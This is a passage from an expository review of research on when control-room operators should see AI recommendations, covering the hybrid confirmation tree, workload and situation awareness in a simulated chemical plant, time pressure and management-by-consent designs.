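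The last assumption is easy to overlook. HR and FAR describe how people respond to advice that contradicts their own answer, but in advice-first order people don't record an answer before they see the advice. Researchers have to estimate what they would have said without it, using either other people who worked without AI or the same people on another occasion. In one colonoscopy dataset that Berger's team used, doctors diagnosed the same video clips with and without advice, at least two weeks apart.

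A control room therefore cannot calculate these shares from a log of accepted recommendations. It could estimate them in a simulator by having one group of operators handle scenarios without advice and another handle the same scenarios with the advice shown first.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't depend on people using advice well. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. They call this the hybrid confirmation tree. If both people are equally accurate and all three make independent errors, its accuracy is

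pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

With pH at 0.80, this gives 0.928 for the good AI and 0.864 for the poor one. Both are higher than the totals for either order in the example. The second person would have to decide 26% of cases with the good AI and 38% with the poor one.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets containing about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. In every dataset, the procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

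Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. On average, the AI was right and the person disagreed with it in about 210 of every 1,000 cases. People receiving advice adopted the right answer in about 71 of these (34%), while an independent second person agreed with the AI in about 149 (71%). In another 130 cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People receiving advice kept their right answer in 104 of these (80%), but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 61 (47%).

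The tie-breakers did badly in those 130 cases, presumably because whatever misled the AI tended to mislead people too. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice, which is a serious weakness for safety-critical work. It still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and every error counted the same. A chemical plant operator might reasonably prefer more errors in total if fewer came from following wrong AI advice.

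The comparison also gives the procedure a second person in disputed cases, which the advised people didn't have, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person. The group's other paper on the method, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compares the procedure with a majority vote among humans, which is fairer in this respect. The procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed between 28% and 44% fewer human decisions. In both papers, the gains are for decisions whose right answers could be established afterwards, but a controller's choice between two safe headings often has no single right answer.

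Keeping the judgements independent also requires some care with the software. In a sample of cases from Everett's trial, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them beforehand, compared with 3% when it had not, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. A control system that uses a language model should therefore produce its recommendation before it receives the operator's plan, even if it displays the recommendation later, because its agreement is otherwise worth much less as a check.

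### Whether a control room could staff it

In the ten datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker because people and the AI disagreed. If each operator handles 20 recommendations an hour and each tie takes two minutes to settle, a second person would spend 9 to 20 minutes of every hour settling one operator's ties. For three operators, that would rise to 26 to 59 minutes, leaving the tie-breaker almost no time for other work at the upper end.

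Even these figures are probably optimistic. Disagreements would tend to cluster in busy or unusual periods, and the tie-breaker would need to understand each situation without hearing either proposed answer. Two minutes may not be enough for someone who has been watching a different part of the network, and an urgent conflict may require a decision sooner. With more than two possible actions, the tie-breaker could also choose a third, leaving no majority.

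A tie-breaker is easier to use in a control room where two people already follow the same traffic or the same part of the grid, provided they have not already agreed on a plan. A supervisor could also break ties for several desks if the software treated minor differences, such as five degrees of heading, as agreement. Berger and colleagues recommend using the most skilled people as tie-breakers. In their data, pairing a less accurate person with a highly accurate tie-breaker beat giving the less accurate person advice by 17 percentage points. But the most skilled person on a shift may also be the one everybody needs during a disturbance, and at night there may be no second person at the desk, as at Überlingen.

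For a few consequential decisions made well in advance, such as the next day's switching plan for a power grid or the timetable for closing a railway line, an operator could prepare one plan while the software prepares another. A colleague could then settle any important difference before anyone acts on either plan. Most control rooms could not realistically staff this procedure for every recommendation.

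## What early advice does to workload and situation awareness

An operator who accepts a correct recommendation still has to run the plant or manage the airspace afterwards. Two operators can take the same correct action but differ in how well they understand the situation they have just changed. Whether advice comes before or after the operator's own judgement may therefore matter even when it doesn't change the number of errors.

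Suppose the pressure in a methanol tank starts to fall. Without advice, an operator opens the tank's display, sees that little nitrogen is flowing in, and suspects that the automatic control has failed. The operator then works out how much nitrogen to let in by hand. If software recommends a flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour at the start, the operator can skip these steps and may still save the tank. But if the pressure keeps falling because the nitrogen supply itself has failed, an operator who only followed the recommendation has to start diagnosing the problem at that point.

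When advice arrives before operators have made their own judgement, they no longer have to generate options, which is part of how they come to understand the situation. Early advice can therefore reduce both workload and situation awareness. Operators have more attention available but may not direct it to the process they are controlling.

Advice also adds work. If working out a plan takes g seconds, then the average time an operator spends when a recommendation arrives is roughly

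time with advice = s + c + r·g

where s is the time lost in switching from another task, c is the time spent checking the recommendation, and r is the share of recommendations the operator rejects and replaces with a new plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that g is 60 seconds and s is 5. An operator who checks for 10 seconds and rejects one recommendation in ten spends 21 seconds. An operator who checks for 45 seconds and rejects one in five spends 62, and would have been quicker without the advice. A false alarm adds switching and checking without removing any work at all.

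Operators save the most time when they check the advice least, but a careful check would restore the understanding they lose by not devising the plan themselves. Advice can avoid this trade-off only if checking a plan properly takes much less work than devising one.

### A plant with and without a suggestion box

The most relevant measurements come from a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of its control room with 92 volunteers. The volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant.

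One group had paper procedures and a list of alarms all in white. Another had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. A third group had the coloured alarms and read the procedures on a screen. The fourth had the same screen, plus a box in which an AI suggested what to do. Everyone dealt with three faults in the same order: a failure of the automatic pressure control in the methanol tank, a failure of the tank's main nitrogen supply, and a temperature control failure that could overheat the reactor.

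Amazu's team reported how well participants felt the alarms and procedures supported them, but not their workload or situation awareness. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) reported both in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* for 48 people, 23 with screen procedures alone and 25 who also had the AI. These appear to be largely the same participants as in two of Amazu's four groups, so the papers should not count as independent experiments.

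The table gives average times, in seconds, for the 21 people in each group whose performance the researchers analysed.

| Fault | First action, no AI | First action, AI | Main adjustment, no AI | Main adjustment, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group was faster throughout. The difference in time to first action was statistically significant for the pressure and nitrogen faults, and the difference in adjustment time was significant only for the nitrogen fault. None of the differences was significant for the temperature fault.

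Participants with the AI seem to have worked about as hard as those without it, but with less frustration. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, performance and frustration. The AI group reported less frustration, but the other five ratings and the overall score did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the system reduced workload, partly because the AI group had a lower average heart rate, but that difference was borderline on one statistical test and not significant on another.

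### The loss of awareness

Participants rated their own situation awareness after each fault, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers also questioned them during the work and scored their answers from 1 to 5. The AI group did significantly worse on these questions, a loss that self-ratings could easily fail to detect.

However, the AI group's lower score is weak evidence of lower awareness, because its first two questions were worded differently, according to Amazu and colleagues. The other participants were asked which alarm needed checking first and why, and later why it had gone off and what they intended to do. The AI group was asked what the AI support was about, and whether it was clear what the suggestion required and why.

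Everyone answered the same last question, about what would change in the plant after their action and why. The AI group scored significantly lower on the corresponding measure too, so differences in wording cannot explain the whole loss. But the researchers who scored the answers presumably knew who had the AI, which could have influenced them.

A likely reason for the loss is that the AI's suggestions included only the necessary actions. An ordinary procedure for the plant began with troubleshooting, went on to the control actions and ended with an evaluation of the result. A participant who followed the AI's version could therefore skip the steps that explained the fault and those that confirmed the remedy had worked.

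Mietkiewicz's team suspected that participants had relied on the AI too much. But if the advice was right, participants lost awareness by using the system as intended, not by over-relying on it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the shortened procedure. A suggestion box that kept the troubleshooting steps might have reduced awareness less, but also saved less time.

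Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied the same plant and apparently the same participants. They state in the abstract that the AI increased situation awareness, but in the results they describe lower awareness in the AI group. Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI looked mostly at the suggestions during the first critical alarm, and they opened fewer of the detailed displays for each section of the plant. They may have needed to look less because they were fixing the fault sooner. But someone who has not opened the tank's display has less information for predicting what the tank will do.

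They also found that participants who acknowledged the suggestions more often, and whose control actions stayed closer to them, tended to score higher on awareness. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but it is weak evidence because anyone who paid attention to the suggestion box was bound to do better on questions about it.

### When following the advice becomes a task

The temperature fault made the AI harder to use. Participants could not repair the fault from the control room, so they had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the cause. More alarms arrived in the meantime. The right cooling temperature rose and fell, so the AI kept changing its recommended value. After each change, the box blinked until the participant acknowledged it.

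Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group became less accurate and reported a higher workload in this scenario. Its members strayed further from the recommended values, opened more procedures and took longer to act. Each suggestion may have been easy to follow, but following all of them added work while people were also handling alarms. The fault was also harder for everyone and always came last, when participants may have been tired. Ratings of the procedures fell in all four of Amazu's groups.

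Advice can also change because the software revises its diagnosis. After the main nitrogen supply failed, the AI initially attributed the problem to the control valve. It identified the real fault only when it re-evaluated ten seconds later and the flow was still too low. An operator who had begun to act on the original suggestion would have had to drop it and understand the new one.

The two teams drew conflicting lessons from what seem to be the same sessions. Mietkiewicz and colleagues would use the AI when operators lack time for ordinary procedures, and otherwise encourage them to work through those procedures. Abbas and colleagues concluded that when a situation becomes too complex for operators to follow recommendations precisely, the software should either take over completely or leave them to control it manually. Both could be right if time pressure comes in different forms. A recommendation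 suits a single urgent fault with a clear remedy, but automatic control is probably better for a stream of small corrections.

### Does more automation usually cost awareness?

The suggestion box is one example of a wider question about the degree of automation, or how much of the operator's work the software takes over. Researchers usually expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine performance and lower workload, but also to reduce situation awareness and leave people less able to cope when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

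Amazu and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Mica Endsley and David Kaber for the view that intermediate levels of automation help keep operators involved, but its results were less clear-cut. Thirty people performed a dynamic control task in which either they or the computer could monitor, generate options, select one and carry it out. Performance was significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, possibly because people had to consider the computer's options on top of their own. Sharing the work of finding a solution does not necessarily combine the strengths of both.

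In the same experiment, participants had lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option. Not having to choose may have left them more attention for monitoring. Advice therefore need not reduce awareness, and its effect probably depends on which work it removes and how the operator uses the time saved.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that higher degrees of automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. They also tended to reduce situation awareness and to worsen performance when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once automation began helping people select an action as well as analyse information.

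On this evidence, a display poses more risk to situation awareness once it recommends an action. For example, a control-room display that marks an overloaded power line carries less risk than one that also proposes cutting output at a generator. This partly favors the continuous-support position, provided that the support does not include recommendations.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) challenged the idea that this trade-off carries over to complex work. They studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected effects of a higher degree of automation. Professional operators work in crews, know their plant well and have other ways of keeping track of it, so their awareness may depend less on working out a particular action themselves.

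Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. In their view, it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness badly. They added that it may have had too few participants to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

The reply weakens the claim that the trade-off is absent from complex work, since a small study of professionals can miss a real effect, but it does not show that the trade-off is present there. The formaldehyde experiments do not settle the question either. They used a process plant, but their participants were mostly students who had just learned how it worked, and such people have the most to gain from working through a procedure. The loss of awareness is best treated as a real risk whose size among experienced operators is unknown.

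### Showing the facts before the recommendation

If people lose awareness because they skip the assessment, one remedy is to take them through the relevant facts before they see the advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this in two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw nothing about the conditions, some viewed information on satellite positions, dust storms and the entry angle, and some also answered questions about that information. Everyone then studied six charts of a proposed trajectory, decided, saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision.

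In one experiment, the AI was always right. Before they knew its recommendation, people who had seen the conditions typically chose the same answer as the AI 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not. Once they knew it, average agreement was around 90% whether or not they had seen the conditions, so the extra information made no detectable difference to their final decisions.

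The information was more useful in the other experiment, where the AI was right only 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it. The trade-off ran in the opposite direction here, as people did more of the assessment themselves and reported more effort and mental demand.

The study design made the remedy look more effective than it might be in practice. The AI failed in particular weather conditions, and only some participants received information that included the weather, which gave them a clue to the AI's weakness. They also learned the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct, before judging the trajectory. Srivastava and colleagues used agreement with the AI as a crude measure of shared awareness, but agreement is weak evidence of what a person would notice next in a changing situation.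 The task had no time limit, and the participants were not professionals.

A control room could apply the idea without a quiz by showing a grid operator the line's load, its temperature and the equipment under repair for a few seconds before a proposed switching plan appears. The operator would have to want to look at those facts, because a delay spent just waiting for the plan adds time without improving awareness.

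### Showing the software's reasoning

Another remedy is transparency, which means showing how the software reached its result. Most tests have shown the reasoning together with a recommendation, so they don't show whether the reasoning would help operators decide for themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the reasoning from the recommendation.

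In one experiment, 142 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. They had a minute for each choice. For half the missions the software recommended a vehicle, and its recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. One group saw no reasoning. Another saw bars giving the software's score for each vehicle, and a third also saw how obstacles such as traffic had changed those scores.

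Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and cut the time for correct decisions from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds, but had no detectable effect on reported workload. Advice in the formaldehyde plant also improved performance without reducing reported workload.

The reasoning displays improved accuracy significantly when the software made a recommendation, but not when it didn't. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people without a recommendation have more reason to study the display. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the displays' benefits in the two cases, so the results don't show that reasoning helps only alongside advice. The displays may have helped a little in both cases.

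Recommendations may have reduced scrutiny. Participants also had to judge whether the software's calculations were accurate, and they were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much by itself. Without recommendations, the displays also raised workload, which would make sense if participants were examining them more closely.

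More detail sometimes reduced workload. People who could see how the software had calculated its scores decided about four seconds faster than those who saw only the final scores, and rated their workload at 53 out of 100 instead of 59. The detailed version used simple symbols, so participants could see at a glance that an obstacle was missing. Those who saw only the final scores had to redo the calculation to find the error. This favours showing control-room operators the few facts that would reveal a mistake, rather than a confidence score.

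The experiment did not measure situation awareness directly. Each mission also ended when the participant made the choice, so the experiment could not show whether people who had accepted a recommendation would be slower to notice trouble afterwards.

### Advice that adapts to the operator's load

None of these experiments varied when a recommendation appeared, so their results can suggest how early advice affects an operator but do not compare it with later advice. The formaldehyde experiments compared having an AI with not having one. The studies in the 2014 meta-analysis, and the nuclear experiment that challenged it, concerned how much the automation did. Srivastava's team varied the information people had beforehand but always showed the advice after an initial decision. Gegoff's team varied whether advice and reasoning appeared.

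The experiments that varied timing, such as those with veterinary radiologists and car drivers, mainly measured accuracy, reliance, trust or speed. Their closest evidence on situation awareness is that physicians who made an initial diagnosis went through the clinical information more thoroughly. A direct test would be simple to run in the formaldehyde plant. All participants would receive the same suggestion, some as soon as the software produced it and others after naming the fault, and would answer the same questions about what the plant would do next.

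Until someone runs such a test, one option is for the system to hold back its recommendation when the operator has time to think and offer it early when the operator is overloaded. The Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a SESAR project on air traffic control, is built around this kind of adaptation to workload. It adapts based on a combination of estimates of the controller's current mental state, drawn partly from physiological signals, and predictions of the tasks and workload that approaching traffic will bring.

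A trigger based on measured load can respond only once the controller is already busy, which is the worst time to introduce something new to check. A trigger based on predicted load can act earlier. If traffic is due to peak in 15 minutes, the assistant could offer a plan now, while the controller still has time to examine it. Pilots who prepared for a diversion during normal flight benefited similarly from working early. But if the prediction is wrong, the controller will have spent a quiet period on a problem that never occurred.

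Physiological signals are also hard to interpret. In the formaldehyde plant, the AI group had a lower average pulse but higher skin conductance, which normally rises with arousal. Neither difference was firmly established, but a system might have classified the same participants as relaxed based on pulse or stressed based on skin conductance.

Abbas and colleagues tried a trigger that needs no sensors on the body. They trained a statistical model on plant readings, alarms and the participants' actions, such as how many procedures they opened and how often they used the manual controls. It predicted with 95.8% accuracy who would fail to control the temperature fault, in some cases well before the failure. The researchers proposed using such predictions to warn the operator or supervisor, or to ask permission for the software to take over. They made the predictions from recorded sessions, so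 it is unknown whether a warning would have prevented any failures or only given a struggling operator another message to deal with.

Adapting to load also makes the system less predictable. A controller who sees no recommendation has to know whether the software has found no problem or is holding advice back because the controller should be able to manage without it. Mistaking one for the other could lead to an error of omission. A small indicator that a recommendation is available would remove the doubt, though the controller may then open the recommendation straight away.

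Overloaded operators are the least able to check advice. If an assistant responds to high workload by making recommendations earlier, they would arrive when operators are most likely to accept a wrong one. The assistant could instead take over routine work, such as transferring flights to the next sector, so that the controller has more time to decide how to resolve a conflict between aircraft.

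## When there is too little time for the operator to judge first

An operator can run short of time without being overloaded. A single fault on a quiet shift may leave little more than a minute to respond, and an operator who judges first has to both make that judgment and consider the advice within that minute. Whether there is enough time for both depends on the time budget, which is the time until the event minus the time the action needs to take effect.

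Suppose a power line will disconnect in 90 seconds unless the operator relieves it, and the remedy takes 20 seconds to work. The budget is 70 seconds. The operator needs 40 seconds to reach a judgement, 15 to compare it with the software's recommendation and, if they differ, another 20 to decide which to follow. With these invented figures, judging first takes

40 + 15 = 55 seconds if the operator and the software agree

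40 + 15 + 20 = 75 seconds if they disagree

If the operator judges first, there is therefore enough time when the operator and the software agree, but the process runs five seconds over when they disagree. Agreement may reassure the operator, but it doesn't change the action taken. The advice could change the outcome only when they disagree, and then the operator has no time to use it.

With 75 seconds or more, the operator could judge first and still settle a disagreement. With 55 to 75 seconds, the operator would discover the disagreement but have to choose a plan before resolving it. With less than 55 seconds, the operator would not have time for a full comparison, and with less than 40, could not even finish judging. The limits would vary from case to case, and disagreements probably arise most often in difficult cases, where judging takes longest.

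Showing the advice first is quicker. If checking a recommendation also takes 15 seconds, an operator who rejects it has 55 seconds left to work out another plan, which is enough. But this helps only if a 15-second check reveals what is wrong with the recommendation. The operator has to make that check without having first formed a judgment to compare the recommendation with.

### Logic puzzles with a countdown

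In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders with and without time pressure. The 316 online participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to five medicines. Two medicines worked, and the better one addressed more of the symptoms. An AI recommended the better medicine 60% of the time, the other working medicine 20% of the time, and a useless one 20% of the time. It also gave a reason that participants could check against the rules.

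One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, and a third answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. For a fourth group, the arrangement varied at random from puzzle to puzzle. Some people in each group worked for 20 minutes without a clock. The others saw a countdown for the session and a second timer that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle, plus 20 seconds to revise when the recommendation came after their first answer. They could carry on past the limit, but the timer turned red and counted into negative numbers.

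In the table, an answer scores 100% for the better medicine, 50% for the other one that works and 0% for one that doesn't. Overreliance is how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when the AI had not recommended the better medicine.

| Group | Average score: no timers / timers | Seconds per puzzle: no timers / timers | Overreliance: no timers / timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
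| Recommendation first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mix | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Without timers, the three AI groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With timers, people who saw the recommendation first were significantly faster than those who answered first, and significantly more likely to follow a faulty recommendation. The two groups' scores were still about the same.

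Whether the faster order was better depends on what one counts. At these average speeds, people who saw the recommendation first would get through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, and those who answered first about 22. The faster group would earn about 22 points instead of 17, but would also follow about seven faulty recommendations instead of four. That could be worthwhile for someone with a long queue of minor cases. An operator with one serious fault and 70 seconds to deal with it gains little from finishing in 41 seconds instead of 55. The extra speed matters most when the operator has between 41 and 55 seconds.

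The puzzles also differ from control work in ways that make the advice look safer. Participants had everything they needed on the screen and could easily verify the AI's reason, whereas a dispatcher checking a proposal to hold a train may need a fact that no display shows. On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all of the overreliance, because participants might have chosen the inferior medicine on their own.

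Swaroop and colleagues had earlier run the puzzles with 159 people, who worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. After a block with timers, participants stayed fast even when the timers were gone. Operators who get used to accepting recommendations quickly during busy periods might likewise keep doing so when they have time to think, so more time alone may not restore careful checking.

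### Who gains from slowing down

Participants also differed in how often they went along with faulty recommendations, which the averages don't show. Swaroop's team split them in half on this measure. The tendency was fairly stable, since behaviour in the first half of a session predicted behaviour in the second.

The contrast was clearest when the random-mix group worked on the harder puzzles with timers. Participants who relied more on the AI scored 55% when they saw its recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way but were faster when they saw the recommendation first. Making everyone answer first would therefore have slowed some people down without improving their answers.

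This analysis was exploratory, with probably only a couple of dozen people in each half of that group. The result would also be hard to apply in a control room. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the people who relied too much on the AI, so a system would have to learn this from how each operator responds to wrong recommendations. These should be rare in real work, and it may not be clear until later that they were wrong, but a simulator could supply them deliberately.

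Switching between the two orders may have its own drawback. Among people working without timers, those in the random-mix group relied more often on faulty advice shown first than those who always saw the advice first. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, in which people rely more on help they receive less often. They did not find this effect among people working with timers.

### Where the shortage of time falls

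When operators judge first, a deadline can shorten the time for judging or the time for considering the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited each of these times separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants did spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. They always gave an initial answer without AI, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer.

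Limiting the time before the initial answer had different effects in the two tasks. Participants followed the AI's suggestion more often when they had longer to make the final decision, but they generally tended to keep their initial answers. If a designer protects the operator's time to judge first by cutting the time afterwards, the operator may therefore judge independently but ignore the advice. In the example, the last 20 seconds are the most important to protect.

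These results suggest that people anchor more strongly when they are short of time, whether on the software's answer or on their own. The pattern is not entirely consistent, because Swaroop's participants who answered first also followed faulty advice slightly more often when they had timers.

Experts doing a familiar task are also somewhat drawn towards the software's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

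The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + a × own earlier estimate + b × AI estimate

Without the countdown, the weight experts gave their own earlier view (*a*) was 0.57 and the weight they gave the AI (*b*) was 0.41. With it, *a* fell to 0.50 and *b* rose to 0.48, making the two almost equal. A separate measure of how far the experts moved towards the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54.

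Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct answers more often, but it may have made the resulting errors larger. The researchers counted cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the right side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing, but the final estimate was on the wrong side, as the AI's was. There were 19 such cases among 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but the comparison is uncertain because there were so few cases.

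Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been reasonable. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, so their own estimates deserved less weight. With the AI, the average error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points. The shift in weights may also overstate the AI's influence. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one attempt to the next, so an expert's earlier estimate would predict the final one less well even if the AI's influence stayed the same.

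The experts' confidence would not have revealed the change. When they used the AI, it averaged 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 under it, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), apparently an earlier analysis of the same experiment. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is mildly encouraging for control rooms staffed by experienced operators, provided that the recommendations they reject are the wrong ones.

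Other research on reliance under time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Whether advice came before or after people made their own judgement could explain some of these conflicts, but so could how hard the advice was to check or how reliable people thought the system was.

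### Letting the deadline set the order

Early advice is more useful when deadlines are short. In the puzzle experiment, average scores were 15 points lower with timers than without them for people working without AI, but only three points lower for people who saw the recommendation first. An operator who would otherwise have no plan in time may be better off with a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, although the short deadline also makes the operator less likely to notice when it is wrong.

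A possible compromise is to show the recommendation when the operator records a judgement or when just enough time remains to use the advice, whichever comes first. In the power-line example, comparing and resolving take 35 seconds, so with a 70-second budget the recommendation would appear after 35 seconds at the latest. The operator would lose the last five seconds of judging but could still settle a disagreement. With 50 seconds available, the recommendation would appear after 15 seconds at the latest, and with 35 seconds or less, it would appear immediately.

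This rule moves gradually from judgement-first to advice-first order as the available time shrinks. None of these experiments tested it. The software would need a reasonable estimate of how long operators take to judge, and a dependable forecast of the event. Earlier warnings would give operators more time, but early forecasts tend to be less reliable. A recommendation that arrives while an operator is still reasoning may also interrupt that reasoning.

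The software's confidence could guide where operators spend their time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes an experiment in which people had more time for decisions when the AI was less confident. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the extra time reduced anchoring and let people rely more on their own knowledge. Participants had information that the researchers had deliberately withheld from the AI. Extra time is less valuable to an operator who has only the same sensor readings as the software.

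If three alerts arrive together and a control system's confidence is reliable, the system could use it to direct the operator to the alert where a human check is most likely to matter. This would not give the operator more time, because the system cannot postpone a line failure when its confidence is low.

### Approving an action or vetoing it

When even a quick decision takes too long, the designer can shorten the steps that follow it. Under action on consent, often called management by consent, a grid operator could approve a sequence of switching operations instead of entering each one. If entering them by hand took 15 of the 20 seconds that the remedy needs, approval would increase the time to decide from 70 seconds to nearly 85, enough to settle a disagreement.

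Action unless vetoed, or management by exception, goes further, because the action goes ahead even if the operator has not responded when time runs out. In those cases, acting is better than waiting if

p × harm of omitting a right action > (1 − p) × harm of taking a wrong action

where p is the probability that the proposed action is right. If p is 0.95, acting is better unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as omitting a right one. If p is 0.80, the limit falls to four times. The relevant p is the software's accuracy when operators fail to respond. This may be well below its average, because operators are most likely to hesitate over unusual cases.

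Requiring the operator's consent protects against errors only if the operator understands what the software is about to do. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. Some conflicts came from incompatible goals within an instruction, and others from the automated flight systems carrying out an instruction inappropriately.

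The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the proposed actions. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting its behaviour.

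Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing more than a pilot asked. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight management computers also delete the altitude limits already entered for the descent. Pilots tend to check whether the system has done what they expected, so they look for the new runway and may never notice that the limits are gone. Even a careful pilot can miss this, because nothing about changing the runway suggests a need to check the altitude limits.

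A request for consent should therefore show everything that will change, including effects the operator did not ask for. Layout also matters. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. When time is short, a brief list of changes marked on the operator's usual display would probably work better than a complete page the operator has to find.

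In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots by the same two researchers, most pilots preferred automation that needed their consent, and the reason they cited most was control. Their preference shifted towards automation that could act on its own when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. Letting automation act on its own makes sense for routine tasks such as changing a radio frequency. It is riskier for important actions, because Olson and Sarter's descents suggest that time pressure also makes pilots worse at noticing what the automation is doing wrong. In the survey, 78% of pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point.

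Mary Cummings's paper *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a much harsher case, in which operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators lacked training in a very complex system. In the power-line example, an operator who had already formed a judgement could not even compare it with the proposal in ten seconds. With so short a veto period, the operator is formally responsible for an action but has no realistic chance to evaluate it.

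Cummings argues that such failures raise questions of responsibility as well as usability. If almost nobody could have detected the error in the time allowed, the people who designed the rule and set the veto period in practice made the decision to act. They should judge the system as they would an automatic one, by how often it acts wrongly when nobody intervenes.

A designer can at least avoid making the veto period shorter than necessary. In the example, software that acts ten seconds after making its proposal wastes 60 seconds the operator could have used. It could instead wait until the budget is nearly gone, leaving a few seconds in case the event comes early or the remedy takes longer than expected.

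### Judging before the emergency

An operator who has too little time to judge during an emergency can do some of the judging beforehand. Suppose the grid operator decided an hour ago what to do if this line became overloaded. Recognising that the plan applies might take 10 seconds, instead of the 40 needed to devise one. With another 15 seconds to compare the plan with the recommendation and 20 to resolve a disagreement, the total is 45 seconds. That is well within the 70 seconds available, so the operator can again judge before seeing the recommendation.

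The diversion experiment provides some evidence for this, since its airline pilots decided sooner in the medical emergency when they had both prepared and received a recommendation. But preparation helps most when the operator also checks whether conditions have changed. A plan to shift power through a neighbouring line is dangerous if somebody has since taken that line out of service. The recognition step should therefore include checking the few facts the plan depends on, and the software could monitor those facts and mark the plan as out of date when one changes.

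Rehearsal serves a similar purpose for emergencies that give no warning. A crew that has practised a response, as the Boeing pilots at Überlingen had, can start it without first working out what to do.

People can learn what to do and still fail to remember it when they need it, a problem Olson describes as inert knowledge. For example, pilots may have learned how to program a holding pattern but be unable to do it in flight. The problem is common with actions that people rarely perform, which include most emergency responses. Practice should therefore recreate the alarms and displays that operators will encounter, and happen often enough that these cues bring the response to mind.

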